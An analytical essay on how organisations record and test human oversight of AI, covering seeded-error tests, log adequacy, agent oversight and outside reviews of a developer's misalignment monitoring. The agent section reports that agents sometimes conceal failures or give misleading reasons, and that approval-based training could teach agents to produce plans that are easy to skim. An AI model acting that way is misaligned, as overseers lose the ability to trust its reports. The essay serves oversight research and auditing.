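The inspection has had some effect. VA OIG issued an early warning in January, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the department then added a patient safety representative to one of its AI committees. The department has since accepted two of the inspectors' three recommendations in full and the other in principle, with a target date of April 2027 for all three.

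The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence. They disclosed this, confirmed the output against the original material, and reasoned that their use wasn't high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. That may well be correct, but readers have to trust the inspectors' judgment, as they do whenever an agency classifies its own system.

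### Is publication worth it?

The UK government estimates that a team needs only three to five hours to produce a public record once it has the information. As a result, senior officials learn which tools they are accountable for, teams may notice problems early, and the public body may receive fewer freedom of information requests.

Publication also helps outsiders catch inconsistencies. Brookings could measure the missing answers because agencies must publish their inventories in machine-readable form. The VA inspectors' best argument was that the department had classed one note-writing tool as high-impact but not the others. Without a written classification, the department could have claimed it had never considered any of them risky.

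The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* describes a March 2026 evaluation of how well ATRS records increase public understanding and trust. Both aims are worthwhile, but a well-written record could increase trust in a tool even if its overseers catch almost none of its errors.

Records also do little for people who don't know they exist. Most Australian government bodies have had to publish statements about their AI use since February 2025, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many are hard to find or uninformative. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026), French law requires public bodies to tell people when an algorithm automated a decision about them, and those people can appeal to a human reviewer. Such a notice reaches those affected when they need it, and could link to the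 public record.

The records also need to be checked for accuracy. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, compared 20 agencies' early inventories with the requirements and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided weren't AI. In a separate audit of the US tax authority, GAO recommended a proper quality check for inventory entries and clearer instructions to staff so that no AI use is left out, and the tax authority agreed.

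Such audits improve the record, but only an inspection like the one at the VA can show what staff do with a tool. That inspection took eight months from start to publication, including a government shutdown, so inspectors can't examine all 445 high-impact systems this way. They could use the inventory to choose which systems to inspect, and the 110 that agencies first presumed to be high-impact and then ruled out would be a good place to start.

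## Testing whether recorded oversight works

Few organisations will get an inspection like the one at the Department of Veterans Affairs, so most will have to test their own oversight or pay someone else to do it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to do this. An auditor can work through a checklist, which is cheap and gives comparable answers. Or researchers can study real overseers and count the errors they catch, which shows whether the oversight works but takes time and expertise.

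### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues give three sample checklist items, all taken almost directly from Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The tests in the last column below illustrate what an experiment could add.

| Checklist item | What a tick establishes | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer knows about the tendency to overtrust AI outputs | Someone told them | Give them wrong outputs and count how many they accept |
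| Training has enabled the overseer to understand the system's capacities and limitations | They took a course | Show them 20 cases and ask which ones the system will probably get wrong |
| A stop button lets the overseer intervene | The button exists | Have them press it in a drill and time how long the system takes to reach a safe state |

A regulator could send the same checklist to 50 banks and compare the answers, and a small company could complete it without hiring a psychologist. But a bank could tick all three items while its credit officers catch almost no errors. A longer list wouldn't solve this, and it is hard to know where to end it, because an auditor could add items on overseers' skills or the maximum length of a shift, each at any level of detail. Langer and colleagues are also unsure how often an organisation should repeat the exercise, and whether evidence of a failure should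 trigger a new one.

In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, for instance by giving only half the officers an explanation of each score. The imaging experiments in radiology are examples. Such experiments require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, whom few compliance departments employ. The results may not apply in another workplace, and they may go out of date when the provider updates the system or the staff change. A single study also rarely settles questions such as which kind of explanation helps, so regulators may have to rely on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

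Both methods need a standard to test against, and some requirements don't have one. Definitions of fairness conflict, and it is hard to say how well an overseer must understand a system's limitations. Langer and colleagues expect this uncertainty to affect small businesses most, some of which may put off using AI because they can't tell whether they comply. The uncertainty could also help a careless company, which can always argue afterwards that its oversight was the best possible.

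As a compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results aren't clear enough. But the most worrying cases may produce very clear checklists. The Polish job centres, for example, could have truthfully ticked "advisers have the authority to change the category". It would be better to decide whether to run an experiment based on how much harm a missed error would do, and to repeat experiments after major changes to the system or its staffing.

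Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, divide checks into controls, such as procedures and documents, and tests of how a system behaves. They regard the two as complementary, since controls establish who is accountable and tests supply the evidence. That is sensible, but they don't apply it to human oversight, for which they list seven controls and no tests. For technical robustness, they list five tests and two controls. Three of the seven oversight controls concern users' consent and preferences, which have little to do with whether anyone catches errors. They don't present the list as exhaustive, so an auditor could add a test of the overseers.

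### What an override rate leaves open

Suppose a bank's model makes recommendations on 20,000 loan applications a year and gets 200 of them wrong. Credit officers also override 200 recommendations, so the error rate and the override rate are both 1%. Those overrides could include all of the wrong recommendations or none of them, so the matching rates don't show whether the officers are catching the model's mistakes.

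| | Every override is right | Officers override at random | Every override is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Model errors caught | 200 | 2 | 0 |
| Model errors missed | 0 | 198 | 200 |
| Sound recommendations overridden | 0 | 198 | 200 |
| Wrong final decisions | 0 | 396 | 400 |

Without the officers, the bank would make 200 wrong decisions. If the officers catch *h* of the model's errors, they miss 200 − *h* and wrongly override 200 − *h* correct decisions, for a total of 400 − 2*h* wrong decisions. The officers therefore reduce wrong decisions only if they catch more than 100 errors, so more than half of their overrides must be right.

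The bank can re-examine all 200 overrides to find out how many were right, which would take 50 hours at 15 minutes per file. Finding the errors that officers missed is much harder. If they caught 160, the other 40 are among the 19,800 accepted recommendations, or about one in every 495. To find ten of them, the bank would have to recheck almost 5,000 files, which would take over 1,200 hours.

### Planting known errors

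A seeded-error test avoids the search, because the testers know where the errors are. Suppose the bank plants 60 wrong recommendations among the officers' files and they catch 48, or 80%. With only 60 errors, luck could have moved this figure by several points. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.8), n is the number of planted errors (60) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 68% to 88%. If the officers are as good at catching the model's 200 real errors, they miss about 40 of them a year, but the true number could plausibly be from 24 to 64. A bank that had promised its regulator to catch at least three-quarters of errors couldn't use this test to show that it does. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take roughly 250 planted errors.

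The average can also hide differences between officers. If six officers each reviewed ten of the planted errors, four might have caught all ten and the other two only four each. The total would still be 48 out of 60, or 80%, but applicants whose files went to the two weaker officers would have far less protection, since those officers caught only 40% of the errors.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call planted errors "canaries". They suggest that an organisation could respond to missed ones by giving the overseer a break, a different task or more training. It shouldn't react to a single miss, though, because an overseer who normally catches 80% of errors will miss at least one of ten planted errors about 89% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge performance,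 and that people may start aiming for a good score instead of doing the job well.

Even a large test can give the wrong answer if the planted errors are unrealistic. Suppose 40 of the 60 were obvious, such as an income with an extra zero, and 20 were subtle, such as a default that belongs to someone with the same name. The officers catch all the obvious errors and eight of the subtle ones, which is again 48 of 60. If 150 of the model's 200 real errors are subtle, officers with the same catch rates would find only 110, or 55%. The bank could copy its planted errors from real ones, but it only knows about those that somebody noticed, which are probably easier to spot.

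Staff who know they are being tested will look harder. They will also expect errors if the bank packs 60 of them into a session of 300 files, because one file in five is then wrong instead of one in 100. Spreading the planted errors over the year would be better, since that raises the share of wrong recommendations only from 1% to 1.3%. The bank should tell officers that it runs such tests, but not which files it uses. It also has to stop every planted recommendation before it affects an applicant. A hospital may be unable to guarantee that when doctors act on a scan within minutes, so it might have to use old scans in a separate session and accept a less realistic test.

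Another weakness of a test made up only of errors is that an officer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. The test also needs sound recommendations so that the bank can count wrong overrides. In the example, if 160 of the year's 200 overrides correct an error, the other 40 replace a sound recommendation with a bad decision. With the 40 missed errors, that makes 80 wrong decisions, fewer than half the 200 the model would make alone but twice what the bank would expect based on the hit rate only.

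Finally, catching an error is useful only if the overseer can still correct it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring detection along with the quality of interventions, the time they take, the overseer's cognitive load and how well the situation recovers. If the bank measured detection alone, it would count an officer who spotted the mistaken default three weeks after the applicant lost the house as a success.

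### When a log can't answer the question

A seeded-error test measures how overseers perform in general. An applicant who disputes a refusal wants to know what happened in one case, and in particular whether anyone could have stopped it. The bank will probably turn to its log, which might read:

*10:04:12, application 5521, refusal recommended. 10:04:40, reviewed, user 318. 10:04:41, refusal sent.*

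An entry like this could count towards the AI Act's duty to record events automatically, but Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log can meet a recording duty and still be useless as evidence that oversight was possible. He asks whether a record has "evidentiary adequacy", meaning that someone could use it to establish a particular fact. A record can be used to answer a yes-or-no question only if some procedure would get the right answer from the record alone.

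No such procedure exists for this entry. User 318 might have been a credit officer who could reverse the refusal, in which case the letter would have waited for her decision. Or she might have been a trainee who could only mark files as read, and the letter would have gone out whatever she thought. The log would contain the same three lines in either case. Protecting it against tampering wouldn't help, since that proves only that nobody changed the lines later.

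According to Janssen, an adequate record needs two things. It must classify events in the terms the law uses, and it must include the relationship that the answer depends on. For the question of whether a human could intervene, that means the person's authority at that moment and the time available to use it. An adequate entry for the same loan might contain:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
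| Event and legal category | 10:04:12: credit model 4.2 recommended refusing application 5521 for $18,000. Creditworthiness assessment of an individual; needs a human decision |
| Authority | User 318, credit officer. Could reverse refusals on loans up to $50,000; permission active at 10:04:12 |
| Time to intervene | System held the letter until she decided; she could withdraw her decision until 17:00 |
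| Information | Application, credit report and income documents available; she opened all three |
| Outcome | 10:13:05: she confirmed the refusal. 17:00:00: system sent the letter |

The line on information goes beyond Janssen's minimum for this question. It is worth adding because an officer who can reverse a refusal but can't see the credit report has little reason to reverse it.

Janssen claims only that these elements are necessary. A bank could fill in every line falsely, or the officer could open all three documents and understand none of them. In his words, the criterion "buys legibility, not truthfulness". He doesn't claim that the AI Act requires this format, but he argues that Article 14 requires people to be able to intervene, and that a log can't establish that they were able to if it omits their authority and the time they had.

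He plans to give the same cases to three panels of experts, one with a bare log, one with a log that also shows how events are connected, and one with a full record. If the panel with the bare log answers the questions about relationships as well as the panel with the full record, he will accept that the criterion is false or trivial for that setting. He has reported no results yet, but the logical argument barely depends on them, since nobody can recover a fact that a record doesn't contain. How often real logs leave these facts out is still unknown. The AI Act's most detailed logging rule, on remote biometric identification, requires logs to include the names of the people who verified a match, but not what powers they had or how long they had to decide.

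### AI agents that take many steps

A credit officer judges one recommendation at a time, but an AI agent may take dozens of actions to finish a task, and an early mistake can affect everything after it. The US guidance on model risk excludes such agents, so a bank that uses them can't simply follow its existing procedures.

Suppose an agent takes 50 important steps per task and has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong. If the errors are independent, about 40% of its tasks will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). An overseer who checked every step and caught 80% of the errors would bring that down to about 10%. But at two minutes per step, she would spend 100 minutes on a task the agent might finish in ten.

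Mitchell and colleagues argue that users can't realistically do this work, and not only because of the time it takes. The overseer is usually the user, who has to grant permissions, check accuracy and anticipate consequences while trying to get something done. After enough requests for approval, people stop reading what they approve. The material they would need to read includes the agent's reasoning, its plans, the tools it chose and the instructions it sent them. All of this appears faster than anyone can follow, and some of it changes or disappears. Users can't safely rely on the agent's own summary instead, because agents sometimes conceal failures or give misleading reasons for what they did.

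Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem gets worse with time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, tired users who approve anything fluent will teach the agents to produce plans that are easy to skim.

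This position paper draws on other people's research, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The argument about volume is hard to dispute. The evidence for lasting damage to people's judgement is more preliminary, and some of it is users' own reports of losing concentration. The feedback loop is a plausible risk, but the paper doesn't measure it in a deployed agent.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, provides more direct evidence. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, a fault that causes no visible failure. Their confidence was about the same for every task, though their success at finding defects varied widely. An auditor who read a log of their activity or asked how sure they were would have learned little about what they missed.

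Checking the finished product isn't enough either. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, notes that an agent can produce the right output for the wrong reasons, so users also have to review how the agent produced it. A violation can also consist entirely of permitted steps. In an example from Janssen, one agent at a company is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and another is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. An overseer who approved each action separately would see nothing wrong. The breach occurs if information from the documents ends up in the messages, and a log can reveal this only if it traces where the content of each message came from.

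Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for anyone to form good habits. They seem right about approvals, but users may still learn which few steps deserve their attention.

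Others think better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since several of their own proposals are tools, but they argue that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no interface can fix an exhausting shift. The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have aligned AI systems with human intentions. They reply that nobody has shown this will happen, and that the laws requiring oversight apply in the meantime.

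Their proposals reduce how much people have to check. An organisation can define which actions an agent may take alone, let it finish a batch of work before someone reviews it, and require explicit verification before any action with serious consequences. Auditors can compare the agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions. Managers can track whether staff approve work faster as it gets more complex, and avoid assigning oversight to people who benefit when the agent's output is approved.

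An accurate record of how people oversee an agent would list the actions that need approval, how many approvals each person gives per hour and how many planted errors they catch. If the entry is "a human approves every step" and the agent takes hundreds of steps an hour, a reader should assume nobody is really checking those steps.

### An outside review of a developer's own account

AI developers also write about how they oversee their models, and outsiders have begun to review what they write. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. The report includes a long section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The section argues that misalignment is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, partly because the company could catch or block dangerous behaviour. An appendix describes how the company monitors its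 own staff's use of its models. Some of this monitoring happens after the model has acted, while other measures can block an action before it happens.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the broader access the company has since announced for independent evaluators, and called their review "relatively lightweight". In the terms used by Langer and colleagues, it was an expert reading of the developer's own record rather than a checklist or an experiment.

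METR's reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They described the risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) headed a section on the review "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". "Affirms" is too strong for a best guess based mainly on limited capabilities, because that reason will weaken as the models improve.

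Anthropic's public report is redacted, and examples that appear only in the internal version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This finding matters most for oversight records because anyone who relied on the published report would probably have had too much confidence in the oversight, even if every sentence in it was accurate.

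Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. According to METR, the company redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but kept their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but an outside audit is worth less if its subject can block publication, because readers never learn about blocked reviews.

METR worked under different terms in November, when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw extensive non-public data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated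 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The reviewers therefore saw more in November, although readers could check less of what the reviewers relied on. METR described each important redaction, which is a reasonable compromise because readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

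More access wouldn't solve every problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. The same lack of testable standards makes Article 14 hard to audit. A bank can at least test its oversight by planting an error in a loan file, because it knows the right answer.

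### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green's 2022 review found that people generally can't do what government oversight policies require of them. Green also argues that such policies do harm. An agency that wants to use a faulty or controversial algorithm can promise that a person will review its outputs. The promise makes the algorithm seem acceptable, so the agency adopts it without dealing with the objections. When the reviewer fails to catch an error, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, although they chose the system and decided how much time the reviewer would have.

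On this view, a template for documenting oversight could make things worse, because a completed form looks like proof of control. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

Records arguably make these failures visible. Without them, an agency can claim its staff review everything, and nobody can contradict it. A record showing 400 applications a day and eight officers makes it much harder to blame one officer for a rushed decision. The Earnest settlement supports this argument because it requires the company to keep the kind of decision records it had allegedly failed to keep.

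But visibility depends on what the record contains and who can read it. The public learned how fast Cigna's doctors signed denials because journalists obtained internal documents. The insurer's own description of its process would not have revealed this. A form that lists only roles and powers would give the agency something to show the critics of such systems whom Green describes, but it would give them no new evidence. To answer the charge of blame-shifting, the record has to include caseloads, test results and the names of the people who set staffing levels.

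The reply is weaker against the charge that oversight legitimises systems nobody should use. Officers might catch 95% of a model's errors, and the record might prove it, but that wouldn't make it right to deny someone a loan because of where they live. Green's demand for a justification before a system is used addresses this problem, and documenting the overseers can't replace that justification.

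Documentation could still help provide the evidence he asks for. A bank could run a seeded-error test in a pilot, with someone outside the lending department setting the minimum hit rate in advance. If its officers caught only 30 of 60 planted errors, the bank would have a good reason on record not to deploy the model.
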